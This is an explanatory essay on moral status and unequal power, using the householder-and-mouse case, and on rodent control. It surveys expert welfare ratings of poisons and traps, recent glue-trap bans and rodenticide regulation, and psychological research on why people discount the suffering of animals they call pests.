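# How powerful agents treat less powerful beings: moral status, indifference and unequal power

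## What is moral status, and what does unequal power have to do with it?

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about which beings have moral status and what everyone else owes them. They disagree most about beings, such as animals, embryos and newborn children, that cannot argue for themselves and whose fate depends on someone more powerful.

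A power asymmetry is a relation in which one party can greatly affect the other and has little to fear in return. For example, a householder who finds a mouse in the kitchen has nearly all the power. The householder can poison the mouse, trap it, carry it out to the garden or leave it alone. The mouse can spoil some food and leave droppings in a drawer, but it cannot bargain, complain or take revenge.

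Even a thoroughly selfish person will often hold back from harming a neighbour, because the neighbour might retaliate or the police might step in. The mouse has no such protection. The only things that might restrain the householder are their own values or a rule that other people have made for the mouse's benefit. It is therefore important to know whether the mouse matters morally, and how much.

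### Agents, patients and duties

The householder is a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. The mouse is not. If it gnaws through a cable and starts a fire it has done damage but no wrong. It may still be a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A baby is a patient and not yet an agent. Kant held that only moral agents are ends in themselves. The American philosopher Tom Regan broke with him on this point: Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, gives many animals the same right to respectful treatment as the humans who read his book. (Regan keeps the word "patient" for beings that lack agency. In the wider sense the householder is a patient too.)

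An act can be wrong without wronging the thing it is done to. *Moral Status*, a chapter of a bioethics textbook, gives the example of someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason. If that is wrong, it wrongs the people with a claim to the painting, not the painting itself. Under the chapter's formal test, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Many philosophers also recognise a highest level, full moral status, which they usually ascribe to adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the core of full moral status as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, even to save several others. If an emergency overrides this presumption, there is still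 something to regret.

According to the textbook chapter, a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The chapter's argument is that without sentience, nothing can go well or badly from a being's own point of view. Other philosophers base moral status on reason, species or life itself.

People who deny that the mouse has any standing can still think the householder has duties about it. An agent owes a direct duty to the being itself. An indirect duty concerns the being, but the agent owes it to someone else, such as the owner. Regan's (1985) essay *The Case for Animal Rights* gives the example of a neighbour who kicks your dog. On an indirect view, the neighbour has wronged you, by upsetting you or damaging your property, but has not wronged the dog, any more than smashing your windshield would wrong your car.

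Suppose the mouse in the kitchen is a child's pet, escaped from next door. On an indirect view, the householder must not poison it, because of the child. If the mouse came in from the garden, and nobody owns it or will miss it, the householder has almost no duty to spare it, although its pain may be the same. Many people will find that hard to accept. *Moral Status* supports this objection with a case in which someone beats an unowned bird to death for no reason and can be sure that no one will ever find out. The act still looks wrong, and neither property nor other people's feelings can explain why.

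Kant's own version of the indirect view handles this case a little better, since he thought that cruelty to animals might lead to habits that affect how we treat humans, and those habits can form even when nobody is watching. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a reason to avoid cruelty for the sake of other people. Even if Kant was right about the psychology, his account would leave out any concern for the bird itself.

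### Cruelty, indifference, discounting and overriding

A householder who decides to kill the mouse may do so in quite different frames of mind. Suppose that an act brings the stronger party a benefit B and the weaker party a harm H, and let w be the moral weight of that harm, meaning how much it counts against a comparable harm to the stronger party. At w = 1 the two count equally. Someone who decides by weighing goes ahead only if

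B > wH

Indifference means setting w to 0, so the harm doesn't count and any benefit is enough reason to go ahead. Discounting means setting w between 0 and 1, so the harm counts, but less than a comparable harm to the householder would. Overriding means giving w a positive value, finding that wH is smaller than B, and going ahead for that reason.

Discounting and overriding can occur in the same decision. A householder who sets w at 0.01 and then finds the mouse's interests outweighed has first discounted them by 99 per cent and then overridden them. In *The Moral Implications of Human and Animal Vulnerability*, Martin (2023) holds that overriding a claim need not wrong anyone, since other claims may be more urgent, but that discounting it out of bias or personal preference makes the weighing unfair.

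Cruelty is harder to classify. Regan's essay applies the word both to people who enjoy another's suffering and to those who merely lack sympathy for it, and by that definition much indifference is cruelty. It seems more useful to keep the word for people who want the harm. The indifferent householder would be just as satisfied with a painless method, since H is only a side effect. For a cruel person, H is part of what makes the act attractive, so it is part of B.

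A small example shows how much can depend on whether w is exactly zero. The householder is choosing between two traps. The slow one kills over many hours, causing a harm of 40, and its benefit to the householder is 10. The quick one causes a harm of 8, but its benefit is 9 because it costs a little more. These figures are invented, and there is no way to measure the real ones. The table gives B − wH for each trap.

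| Weight w | Slow trap | Quick trap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | slow |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8.2 | quick |
| 1 | −30 | 1 | quick |

The indifferent householder buys the slow trap because it is cheaper. A householder buys the quick trap instead once w, the weight given to the mouse's suffering relative to a human's, passes 1/32, or about 0.03, so a little concern for the mouse is enough to change the choice. With these numbers, even a householder who counts the mouse's suffering equally with a human's may kill it, provided the trap is quick, so indifference changes only the method of killing.

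Indifference can also be a fault when it causes no harm. Suppose the householder puts out poison without a thought for the mouse, but the mouse never touches it, so H is zero. The Stanford entry describes a non-utilitarian view on which failing to give a being's interests their proper weight in deliberation already wrongs that being. Martin agrees that some wrongs are harmless, and one of her examples is a person who tries to shoot someone with a gun that turns out to be unloaded. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, can treat the householder's thoughtlessness as a dangerous habit without having to say that it wronged this mouse.

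H and w are easy to confuse. "A mouse has little to lose by dying" is a claim about H, while "It's only a mouse" is usually a claim about w. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is not very bad for most animals, and that there is therefore far more reason to save an ordinary adult human than a rabbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the human and the rabbit could still have the same moral status, because the size of the loss could account for the whole difference. (McMahan does think their status differs, but on the basis of other arguments.) So a householder who saves a child from a fire before a mouse has not necessarily discounted the mouse's interests.

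People who believe in degrees of moral status think some discounting is correct. In one version of this view, there are strong reasons not to kill a dog and only very weak reasons not to kill a fish, which fits the formula well enough. In another, a being of lower status is protected against some treatments but not others. For example, there might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. A single w cannot express this, so the formula would need one weight for pain and another for death.

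Rights theorists reject the weighing. For Regan, beings that perceive, want, remember and care what happens to them are "subjects-of-a-life", and no sum of benefits to others can justify intentionally harming one of them. He objects that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing only the sweet or bitter liquid inside. In the 1985 essay he imagines killing his rich, disagreeable Aunt Bea and giving much of her money to a children's hospital. He holds that this would be murder even if it produced more good overall. Raising w does not answer this objection, because even at w = 1 a large enough B would justify the harm. It is less clear how far Regan's view protects the mouse, because he cautiously draws the line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, and few wild house mice live that long. He insists, though, that other animals may qualify.

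*Moral Status* takes a position in between. It holds that comparable interests count equally, so w is 1 for every sentient being, and that trade-offs are permissible unless someone's rights block them. Persons have these rights, beings with some awareness of themselves over time have weaker ones, and sentient beings with no self-awareness have none. If the mouse has no self-awareness, the householder may trade off its interests, provided they get full weight, but nobody may trade off Aunt Bea's interests in this way.

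### Being weak and counting

Whether the mouse matters morally is a separate question from whether its weakness changes what the householder owes it, but people often confuse the two. Some feel that a creature must matter because it is so helpless. Others conclude that the powerless have no claim to justice, a line of thought that goes back to David Hume's remarks on creatures too weak to resist us.

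Helplessness alone cannot give a being moral status, since a china cup is as much at the householder's mercy as the mouse is. Martin imagines someone attacking a human replica that has no experiences with a knife. She argues that the replica is vulnerable in the way a computer is, and that the attacker neither harms nor wrongs it. She also treats "Who is morally relevant?" and "Who is vulnerable?" as separate questions, because she allows that a being may matter on some other ground, such as its dignity.

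In Martin's account, power determines who has the duty to consider a being's interests. When a moral agent has power over whether a being's interests in its own welfare are satisfied, the agent must consider those interests fairly and impartially, and the being has what Martin calls a claim on the agent. The mouse has a claim on the householder, who decides whether it lives, but not on a stranger who has no means of affecting it. The claim is only to fair consideration, so the agent may still decide against the being.

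Weakness matters at a later step. Martin calls individuals particularly vulnerable if they run a higher risk than others that those in power will ignore their claims or consider them unfairly. Martin thinks they should get extra attention until their risk falls to the ordinary level. This does not give their claims priority over others', and the duty rests on the claim to fair consideration that they already had, not on vulnerability itself. In the formula, the mouse's weakness gives the householder, who is judging his own case and would like the cheap trap, a reason to check that he has not let w fall to zero without noticing, but no reason to raise w. This will not persuade someone who denies that the mouse's interests count, since Martin's account of power starts from interests that already do.

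Healey and Pepper (2025) argue in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* that extensive power over an animal must be justified by the animal's interests, not by the owner's wish for company. Part of their case is that people with power may misjudge what an animal needs, disregard it, or use the animal for their own ends, and that exposing an animal to these risks without good reason is objectionable even before anything goes wrong. They borrow four marks of a dangerous relationship from the political theorist Robert Goodin: power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the relationship provides to protect its vital interests, it can get this nowhere else, and the stronger party decides at will whether to provide it.

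A pet dog meets all four conditions, but the kitchen mouse clearly meets only the first. It takes crumbs without being given them and could probably find others next door. Healey and Pepper's main target is power that laws and customs create and maintain, rather than the mere fact that one individual is stronger than another, and the householder did not arrange for the mouse to depend on anyone. So their case against pet keeping does not fully apply to the mouse. The danger of disregard does apply, and is if anything greater, because most owners are at least fond of their dogs. Healey and Pepper's argument also assumes that the animals have moral status, and they say it does not cover non-sentient pets, so here too we have to ask which beings have moral status before we ask about power.

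### Does the term add anything?

Some philosophers would drop the phrase "moral status". By the usual definition, a mouse has moral status if it has interests, moral agents have obligations regarding it, and those obligations rest at least partly on its interests. One could say all this without the phrase. Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, argues that other words always convey what we mean by status more clearly, and recommends giving the term up. Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should Be Abandoned*, thinks the concept also does harm. If "status" just means that a being deserves consideration, he argues, the word is trivial and confusing. If it serves to justify giving unequal weight to equal interests, it has implausible results. For example, if humans rank higher because their cognitive capacities are so valuable, then exercising those capacities should take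 priority over human well-being, which hardly anyone believes.

Defenders reply that the term is a convenient shorthand. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) mentions that it also connects agents' duties towards a being with ordinary, non-moral facts about it, such as what it can feel. *Moral Status* adds that talk of rights could not replace the term, because a being might matter for its own sake without having rights that rule out trade-offs.

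The sceptics seem to be right about the householder's decision, because once B, H, w and any rights are settled, the term "moral status" adds nothing. The term is more useful for asking why people have duties to the mouse and none to the cup. In comparisons, though, it is ambiguous. Someone who says that a human has a higher moral status than a mouse may mean that the human has more to lose, that an equal harm to the human counts for more, or that no benefit to others could justify harming the human. A person can believe any one of these and deny the other two.

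## How do people treat the animals they call pests?

Householders, farmers and pest controllers can choose among a dozen or more methods of control, and the most common one takes days to kill.

People call an animal a pest when it conflicts with their interests, whatever it can think or feel. Rodents make up about 44 per cent of mammal species, but *Assessing animal welfare impact of fourteen control and dispatch methods* (De Ruyver, Baert and colleagues, 2023) estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of rodent species cause people problems. Three of these species, the house mouse, the black rat and the Norway (or brown) rat, live alongside people in much of the world. The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka call such animals liminal because they are neither domesticated nor living apart in the wild.

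### Damage, disease and numbers killed

A Norway rat eats 25 to 30 grams of food a day, or about 10 kilograms a year, and spoils far more with droppings, urine and hair. Baker, Ayers and colleagues' instructions for poisoning rats, *Standard Operating Procedure UKRAT005*, also list disease, chewing damage and the risk of fire from gnawed electric wires. Hantavirus, which mice spread, has a fatality rate of 38 per cent, and Barkhurst (2026) reports in *Albuquerque bans the use and sale of glue traps* that it kills several people a year in New Mexico.

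In Britain, the Prevention of Damage by Pests Act 1949 requires people to control rats in some circumstances. British local authorities respond to hundreds of thousands of requests a year to deal with rats, more than for any other vertebrate (Baker, Ayers and colleagues, 2022, *An assessment of animal welfare impacts in wild Norway rat management*).

Poorer people seem to carry more of the burden of dealing with pests. *I don't feel safe sitting in my own yard*, a survey of Chicago residents during a COVID-19 stay-at-home order, mentions tens of thousands of rat complaints to the city each year. Residents of lower-income areas were more likely to have increased their own rodent control, even after the researchers allowed for how often people saw rats, perhaps because they had less faith that the city or their neighbours would act. These tenants have nearly all the power over any mouse they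 find, but little control over the rubbish in the alley that attracts more.

Nobody has a good count of the rodents that people kill, because so many die out of sight. Macdonald (2023), in *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare*, gives 10 to 100 million a year for Europe and many millions, possibly billions, for the world. Sandra Baker, who led the British study, says in a University of Oxford summary that rat management may be the greatest human impact on the welfare of wild animals. Her judgement can only be rough, because both the number of animals and how much each one suffers are uncertain.

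### How the methods kill

Anticoagulants, the poisons that make up most of the market, block the action of vitamin K, which the body needs to make blood clot. A rat that eats the bait stays well at first because the clotting factors already in its blood last for a while. Then it starts to bleed internally and dies after a few days. Baker and colleagues describe bleeding into the gut, muscles, joints and lungs, with severe pain, breathlessness and sometimes paralysis or convulsions. The rat usually stays conscious until it dies.

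Cholecalciferol is vitamin D3, which is poisonous in large doses. It draws calcium out of the bones and deposits it in the kidneys, heart and blood vessels, until the heart or kidneys fail. Death takes 4 to 7 days, according to *Cholecalciferol als bestrijdingsmiddel voor ratten*, a Flemish literature review (Cartuyvels and Baert, 2024). A "non-toxic" bait made of powdered corn cob, which Britain has not authorised, pulls water from the blood into the gut. The animal dies of dehydration and shock, again over several days.

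Some other chemicals work faster. Hydrogen cyanide, which is used to fumigate whole buildings, and carbon dioxide, which some small traps release when an animal enters, kill within minutes. Aluminium phosphide reacts with moisture to release phosphine, a gas that causes severe convulsions. Chloralose reduces brain activity, which lowers the animal's body temperature, and it kills only where the surroundings are colder than 16°C.

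A glue board is a piece of card covered with strong adhesive. It holds the animal without killing it, and the user is supposed to come back and kill it with a blow to the head. Struggling sticks the rat more firmly to the board. It may tear its skin, break bones or chew through its own limbs, and some rats suffocate in the glue. Baker and colleagues assumed that users check the boards every 12 hours, which is best practice. If nobody checks, the animal can take days to die.

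A snap trap knocks an animal out at once or very quickly if the bar strikes hard on the back of the skull or the upper neck, but a weak or misplaced blow can leave the animal bleeding, paralysed or suffocating for some minutes. Electrocution traps pass a current through an animal that steps onto two metal plates, and captive-bolt traps drive a metal rod into the animal's skull.

Someone who catches a mouse in a live trap still has to decide what to do with it. Some people drown it. Others break its neck, which is quick if they know how. Others leave it in the trap until it dies of thirst, hunger, cold or stress, which De Ruyver and colleagues call "deprivation" and count as a separate method of killing.

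### Two expert panels

De Ruyver and colleagues wanted to know how much the target animal suffers under each of fourteen pest control methods that were legal in Belgium. They recruited eight experts: a vet who specialised in rodents, two professional pest controllers, a toxicologist, a laboratory animal scientist, a pest control researcher, a modeller of rodent populations and an animal welfare expert.

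The panel used a two-part scale from Australia. Part A covers everything before the killing. The experts rate the effect on the animal's nutrition, surroundings, health, behaviour and mental state, from none to extreme, and how long it lasts, from seconds to weeks. Together these give a number from 1 (no impact) to 8. Part B covers the death. The experts combine the intensity of the suffering with the time until the animal loses consciousness to give a letter from A (no suffering) to H. A method that only catches the animal gets a number and no letter. The scores estimate only the harm to the animal, not how much that harm should count or what people gain by causing it.

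Each expert first scored the methods independently and could skip any they felt unable to judge. Only five of the eight scored hydrogen cyanide or aluminium phosphide. The group then met online and debated until it reached a consensus.

Anticoagulants got an 8, the worst possible score for the period before death, and the experts judged that the death itself also involved a lot of suffering. Glue boards got a 7, but the experts said an 8 would be fairer if the user doesn't check them several times a day. Drowning scored 6F if the user plunges the rat straight under water. A rat left to swim until it is exhausted suffers for longer. Snap traps scored 3C and captive-bolt traps 1A. Among the less familiar chemicals, aluminium phosphide scored 6E, hydrogen cyanide 5C and chloralose 4C. Cholecalciferol and deprivation scored close to anticoagulants, and electrocution and neck-breaking were among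 the milder methods.

Baker and colleagues had used the same scale a little earlier to assess six methods of killing Norway rats. Their fifteen participants, mostly specialists in rodents, animal welfare and veterinary medicine, spent nine and a half hours on the assessment over two online workshops in December 2020. The table compares the two panels' scores, giving first the score for what happens before the death and then the score for the death itself.

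| Method | De Ruyver and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulants | 8, then a death with much suffering | 5, then G–H |
| Glue board | 7 | 7, then B–D for the blow to the head |
| Drowning | 6F | not assessed |
| Live trap | 5 for one animal, 7 for several | 5–6, then D for the blow to the head |
| Snap trap | 3C | 5, then A–F |
| Captive-bolt trap | 1A | not assessed |

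The two scores for anticoagulants differ mostly because the panels counted the illness in different parts of the scale. Baker and colleagues put the whole course of the poisoning into part B. Their score of 5 for part A covers only the days beforehand, when a rat is wary of a strange box and has lost some of its usual food, and they gave snap traps a 5 for much the same reason. De Ruyver's experts, who gave anticoagulants an 8, evidently counted the illness in part A as well, and they complained that the two parts were hard to separate. The inventors of the scale had given anticoagulants a 1 for part A. With scores this far apart for the same poison, the number is of little use by itself. Both panels agree that anticoagulants cause severe suffering that lasts for days.

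This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Neither study took measurements from rats. The panels used the same scale and much of the same literature, and both assumed that people use each method correctly. That assumption makes snap traps in particular look better than they are in practice, since amateurs often buy poor ones or set them badly. Baker's panel had high confidence in how long anticoagulant poisoning lasts, medium confidence in how intense the suffering is, and low confidence in the intensity for snap traps, so the snap trap score ranges from A to F. A proposed European certificate would narrow that range by requiring a trap to knock the animal out within 30 seconds for the top grade and 180 seconds for the second.

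The scores also apply to one animal at a time. A method that kills some of the rats every month but never reduces the population may cause more suffering in total than a harsher one that does reduce it. De Ruyver and colleagues call this "sustainable killing". Partly for this reason, their experts put prevention first, by removing food and nesting places and blocking holes.

### What the people who order the killing believe

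*Attitudes of clients of Dutch pest controllers towards animal welfare* (van Gerwen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of people in charge of rodent control at Dutch businesses and institutions, conducted in February and March 2020. Of the 248 people who started the survey, 151 could continue because they employed a professional rodent controller, and 108 finished. About 70 per cent of the 151 worked on farms or elsewhere in agriculture. The others worked in various sectors, including local government and food processing.

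One question asked respondents to rate the importance of animal welfare for different groups of animals from 1 to 10. The median ratings were between 7.4 and 9.2 for laboratory animals, farm animals, pets and wild animals other than rats and mice, but 1.1 for rats and mice as pests. The farm group's median for these pests was 1, the lowest possible rating, against 5.5 for the rest. Ignorance of animal pain cannot fully explain such a direct report of indifference, because 56 per cent of the farm group agreed that rats and mice feel pain. At least a few people must therefore have accepted that these animals feel pain and still given their welfare the lowest rating.

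The farm group did care about other kinds of animals. Its scores for them did not differ significantly from everyone else's, and nine in ten of those who finished the questionnaire kept pets or hobby animals. Van Gerwen and colleagues did not ask about feelings such as disgust, so we cannot tell from their survey why this concern did not extend to rats and mice.

The farm group and the experts disagreed almost completely about poison. The farm group rated its effect on the animals' welfare as nil or very low. Yet when asked what matters for the welfare of pest rodents, they most often chose killing them fast, or fast and painlessly, and anticoagulants kill neither quickly nor painlessly. Van Gerwen and colleagues suspect that many of these clients did not know how the poison works. They also suggest that the low scores might reflect a low opinion of rats. A respondent who thinks a rat's suffering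 doesn't matter may well tick "no impact", confusing the size of the harm with its moral weight. But a low opinion of rats can't fully explain the scores, because the same people rated glue boards and drowning as clearly worse than most other methods. They probably knew roughly what happens to a rat on a glue board but were wrong about what happens after it eats the bait.

*Dilemmas in the Management of Liminal Rodents*, which reports an earlier Dutch survey of pest controllers, found that the great majority used rodenticides and also rated them as quite harmful to animal welfare. It calls this the "rodenticide dilemma". Almost half of the pest controllers had trouble weighing the interests of rodents against those of people. Most of the problems they described came from clients, typically because the clients would not pay for enough prevention.

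Clients also gave different weights to the same animal in different places. Asked how heavily the animals' interests should count, from 1 ("do not count") to 10, they gave a median of 1 for mice in a hospital kitchen and 5 for mice in a private garden. Most people would agree that there is more reason to get rid of mice in a hospital, because they are more dangerous to people there. But a mouse can suffer just as much in either place, so someone who was weighing carefully would give more weight to the human interests in the hospital and the same weight to the mouse's. The clients may have meant this, but the questionnaire let them give only one number.

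The respondents volunteered, and almost none came from hospitals or restaurants, so these findings don't represent the Dutch public, or even all clients of Dutch pest controllers.

Chicago residents often used rat poison out of fear and convenience, although they ranked it as the least important way to control rats, according to a 2025 study by Murray and colleagues that *Rat Poison* (Cant, 2026) summarises. A person can put down bait for these reasons without having formed any view about how much a rat's suffering counts, and the poison kills the rat in the same way whether or not they have.

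### One species, three kinds of treatment

Laboratory rats and pet rats belong to the same species as the Norway rats that people treat as pests. European animal welfare law largely treats animals according to their relationship with people. De Ruyver and colleagues list the categories in European and Flemish legislation, which include farm, laboratory, companion, zoo and circus animals. Welfare rules cover rats kept in laboratories or as pets, but people pay very little attention to the welfare of rats living in cellars.

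Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a wild animal under a person's control. An animal in a trap counts as under control, so a wild rat gains this protection once it is trapped. Protect the Wild's *Ban the Use of Rodenticides in the UK* argues that poisoning probably breaks the same law. That looks harder to establish, because a rat that eats bait and later dies in a burrow is not obviously under anyone's control.

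Macdonald asks whether people would be equally relaxed about killing bush babies with the methods they use on rats. Bush babies are about the size of a rat but look cuddly, and neither size nor a furry tail has anything to do with the capacity to suffer. He also points out that people would not tolerate these methods for most other species.

People treat these rats differently partly because the cellar rat spoils food and may carry disease, while the caged pet does not. That gives people a reason to kill the cellar rat but not the pet. Laboratory rats also suffer and die for human benefit, but under rules. Even if such reasons justify killing, they don't justify using a method that takes days to kill instead of one that takes seconds. To justify that, one would have to show that the slow method does something the quick one cannot.

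### Glue traps and poison in law

Legislators have recently begun to ask for such a showing for glue traps. The UK Parliament passed the *Glue Traps (Offences) Act 2022* in April 2022, which van Gerwen and colleagues give as the start of the ban, but the ban did not take effect until 2024. *The Glue Traps (Offences) Act 2022 (Commencement) Regulations 2024* brought the section on licences into force on 22 May 2024 and the new offences on 31 July 2024. Since then, using a glue trap against rodents in England without a licence has been an offence. Only professional pest controllers can get a licence. According to the government's announcement, *Glue traps licensing scheme opens*, they must be protecting public health or safety in exceptional circumstances, with no satisfactory alternative.

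Wales had already banned the use of glue traps in October 2023, becoming the first UK nation with a full ban on their use, according to the animal charity Born Free (2024). Scotland's ban is the broadest but took the longest to introduce. The Scottish Parliament passed it in 2024, but ministers first had to obtain an exemption from UK internal trade rules, which generally allow goods that are legal in one part of the country to be sold in the others. Since 1 July 2026, it has been a crime in Scotland to use, supply or possess a glue trap, punishable by a fine of up to £40,000 or up to 12 months in prison (Scottish Legal News, *Glue trap ban comes into force*).

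In the United States the recent bans have come from cities. In October 2026 the council of Ann Arbor, Michigan, voted unanimously to ban both sale and use. Davis (2026), in *Ann Arbor, Michigan Bans the Sale and Use of Cruel Glue Traps*, gives the fines as up to $250 for a first offence and $250 to $500 for later ones. The ban takes effect 60 days after the city officially publishes it. On 16 November 2026 the city council of Albuquerque, New Mexico, did the same, again unanimously, as the local radio bulletin in KUNM's *TUES* (2026) also reported. It amended the city's ordinance on the treatment of animals to declare the use of glue traps "animal cruelty". (In both cities residents may still use sticky traps for insects.)

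The debate in Albuquerque was partly about whether glue traps help people. Some restaurant owners and pest controllers told the council that they needed the traps to keep customers safe. But Barkhurst reports that neither the state health department nor the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, recommends glue traps against diseases that rodents spread. A mouse that struggles for days urinates, defecates and injures itself, which exposes people to more hantavirus. If the two agencies are right, people lose little or nothing by giving up glue traps, and even a councillor who cares very little about mice has reason to vote for a ban. Some of the concern was also for other animals. Supporters in Albuquerque called the traps "indiscriminate" as well as cruel, and the Ann Arbor ordinance mentions birds, squirrels and cats.

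Anticoagulants have been treated much more leniently, although De Ruyver and colleagues rank them among the worst methods for the animal. Protect the Wild says that a "recent" UK government review found these poisons "markedly inhumane", but doesn't name the document. *The danger of DIY pest control*, a survey of British shops from 2019 and 2020, already attributes that description to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates such products, and counts more than 300 rodenticides on the list for sale to amateurs. Baker and colleagues trace official concern about the pain of internal bleeding to a 1997 report by the Pesticides Safety Directorate. In Flanders, the animal welfare council put anticoagulants first in its list of common methods that score very badly for the animals, in VRvD's *Diervriendelijker beheer van ratten en muizen* (2023).

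The British regulator allows anticoagulant poisons because it considers that people have nothing as good. Farming News' *HSE/ GB public consultation* explains that these poisons meet at least one of the criteria for excluding a substance from the market, but that the regulator approves them as essential to prevent serious danger to human and animal health and the environment. It therefore has to compare them with the alternatives before it authorises or renews a product, and it has asked the public for evidence. The British Pest Control Association replied that no combination of alternatives is as reliable or works on the same scale (*Pest control sector news and updates*, 2025). The association speaks for firms that use the poison every day, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also has more experience than most of what happens when a method fails. Cartuyvels and Baert conclude that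 cholecalciferol, one of the alternatives the association mentions, is no better for rats' welfare.

Many rodents are now resistant to the poison, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that it is reliable. Protect the Wild cites an industry-commissioned report that found some genetic resistance to anticoagulants in 77 per cent of rat tail samples and 94.8 per cent of mouse tail samples collected between 2009 and 2023. Some resistance does not mean that the bait fails every time, and the true proportions could be lower because people may be more likely to send in samples from places where it has already failed.

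If the regulator is right that nothing else protects people as well, it could take the rats' suffering fully into account and still approve the poison. But De Ruyver and colleagues say that governments that have restricted anticoagulants have done so mainly for environmental reasons. Since 1 January 2025, Britain has banned the use of the stronger, second-generation anticoagulants in open areas and waste dumps. The regulator's bulletin, *Biocides*, describes a wider scheme to keep the poison away from other wildlife, which includes testing barn owls for residues. These measures make owls less likely to eat a poisoned rat, but people are still allowed to use the same bait on rats indoors.

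## Why does indifference to weaker beings seem acceptable?

Many people who poison rats without hesitation are fond of other animals. Psychologists have studied how one person can hold both attitudes, though mostly by asking about cows, pigs and dogs rather than rats. Their findings may explain why indifference seems acceptable, but they do not show whether it is. For example, a farmer who learned to despise rats from his father and never reconsidered could still be correct in his low opinion of them.

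Psychological influences may lead people to underestimate the harm an action does to an animal, give that harm too little moral weight when comparing it with the benefit, or not think about the animal at all.

### Labels and disgust

People call an animal vermin because it threatens health or destroys things, but they apply the word unevenly. Young (2006), in *On the Status of Vermin*, compares deer with prairie dogs, burrowing rodents of the American West. Most people find prairie dogs cute, but once someone has labelled them vermin, people feel justified in exterminating them. Deer also do enough damage to count as vermin, and a Pennsylvania farmers' association has put its members' losses at $36.4 million a year, but suburban Americans find deer beautiful and rarely use the word for them. Delon, in *The Rat Problem for the Capabilities Approach*, adds that calling an animal a pest mostly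 reflects facts about people, including who left garbage where the animal could get it.

Neither philosopher tests whether the label changes anyone's mind. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) tested a similar label, "food", by telling participants about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Participants who learned that local people regard it as food thought it less able to suffer, and therefore less deserving of concern. Whether people were responsible for its death made no difference. "Vermin" might work in the same way, but the comparison is only suggestive because "vermin" implies an accusation and "food" does not.

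Ordinary writing shows a similar pattern. *Speciesism in everyday language* used computer models to measure how closely words for different animals are associated with words of concern. Its results are given as d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Words for humans were more closely associated with concern than words for unappealing wild animals (d = 0.83). The gap was about as wide for appealing wild animals (d = 0.86), so being appealing seemed to make little difference. Only words for pets were associated with concern almost as closely as words for humans.

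Disgust is an obvious possible explanation for indifference to rats, but it can also protect animals. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) mentions earlier findings that people who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health. Disgust makes people want to keep away from something, which can save a cow from being eaten but is bad for a rat that has moved into the kitchen.

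### Thinking that the animal has less of a mind

Most people like meat and dislike hurting animals, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease it by believing that the animal doesn't feel much. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave participants dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who ate the beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating the beef only indirectly affected what they thought the cow could feel.

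Bastian and colleagues then ran three studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated the minds of 32 animals. They considered animals with higher ratings less edible (r = −.42, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). We can't tell from this correlation whether people avoid eating animals they think have more developed minds or attribute less mind to animals because they eat them.

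The second study tried to separate the two. Sixty-six meat eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep, and rated each from 1 to 7 on capacities such as pain, fear and planning. A caption said one animal would keep grazing and the other would go to an abattoir. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one bound for slaughter. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the study with 959 American meat eaters and found a slightly smaller effect (d = 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original). They also confirmed the correlation from the first study, although they mention an earlier study by other researchers that found no link between an animal's perceived mind and its edibility.

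In the original second study, participants always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, but the third study makes it unlikely that this order alone explains the lower ratings. Its 120 participants rated a cow or a sheep, did something else for twenty minutes, and then wrote an essay on how meat gets to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in view. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards and half an apple. They then rated the animal whose meat was on the plate. Ratings hardly changed among those expecting an apple (4.40 to 4.38) but fell among those expecting meat (4.31 to 4.03).

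Everyone in the third study had thought about where meat comes from and agreed that they might have to eat some, but only the prospect of actually eating it lowered the ratings. Participants whose ratings fell further also reported slightly fewer unpleasant feelings (r = −.19), as one would expect if they changed their minds to feel better. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study, so the best evidence about people's motives still comes from 120 students at one university.

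"Denial" is a strong word for a drop of about a quarter of a point. Even participants waiting to eat roast beef rated the cow's mind slightly above the middle of the scale. Bastian and colleagues suggest that many small adjustments over a lifetime may become a settled view, until people no longer feel any conflict, but their experiments lasted about an hour at most and could not show this.

Rats fit this account less well than cows, because at least a few of the Dutch farm clients accepted that rats feel pain but still gave rat welfare the lowest possible rating.

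### Giving the same harm less weight

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) measure speciesism, which they define as giving individuals a different moral worth merely because of their species. They tested 27 statements on 1,108 Americans and kept six, including "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." They dropped a statement that it is acceptable to kill animals that destroy human property, such as rats, mice or pigeons. People who agreed with it also tended to agree with the other speciesist statements, so attitudes to pests seem to be part of a wider outlook.

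Scores on the six-item scale were stable when 333 people retook it four weeks later, with a correlation of .88 between their two scores. The average in the first sample was 3.64 out of 7, a little below the neutral point, so the typical respondent leaned slightly against the speciesist statements.

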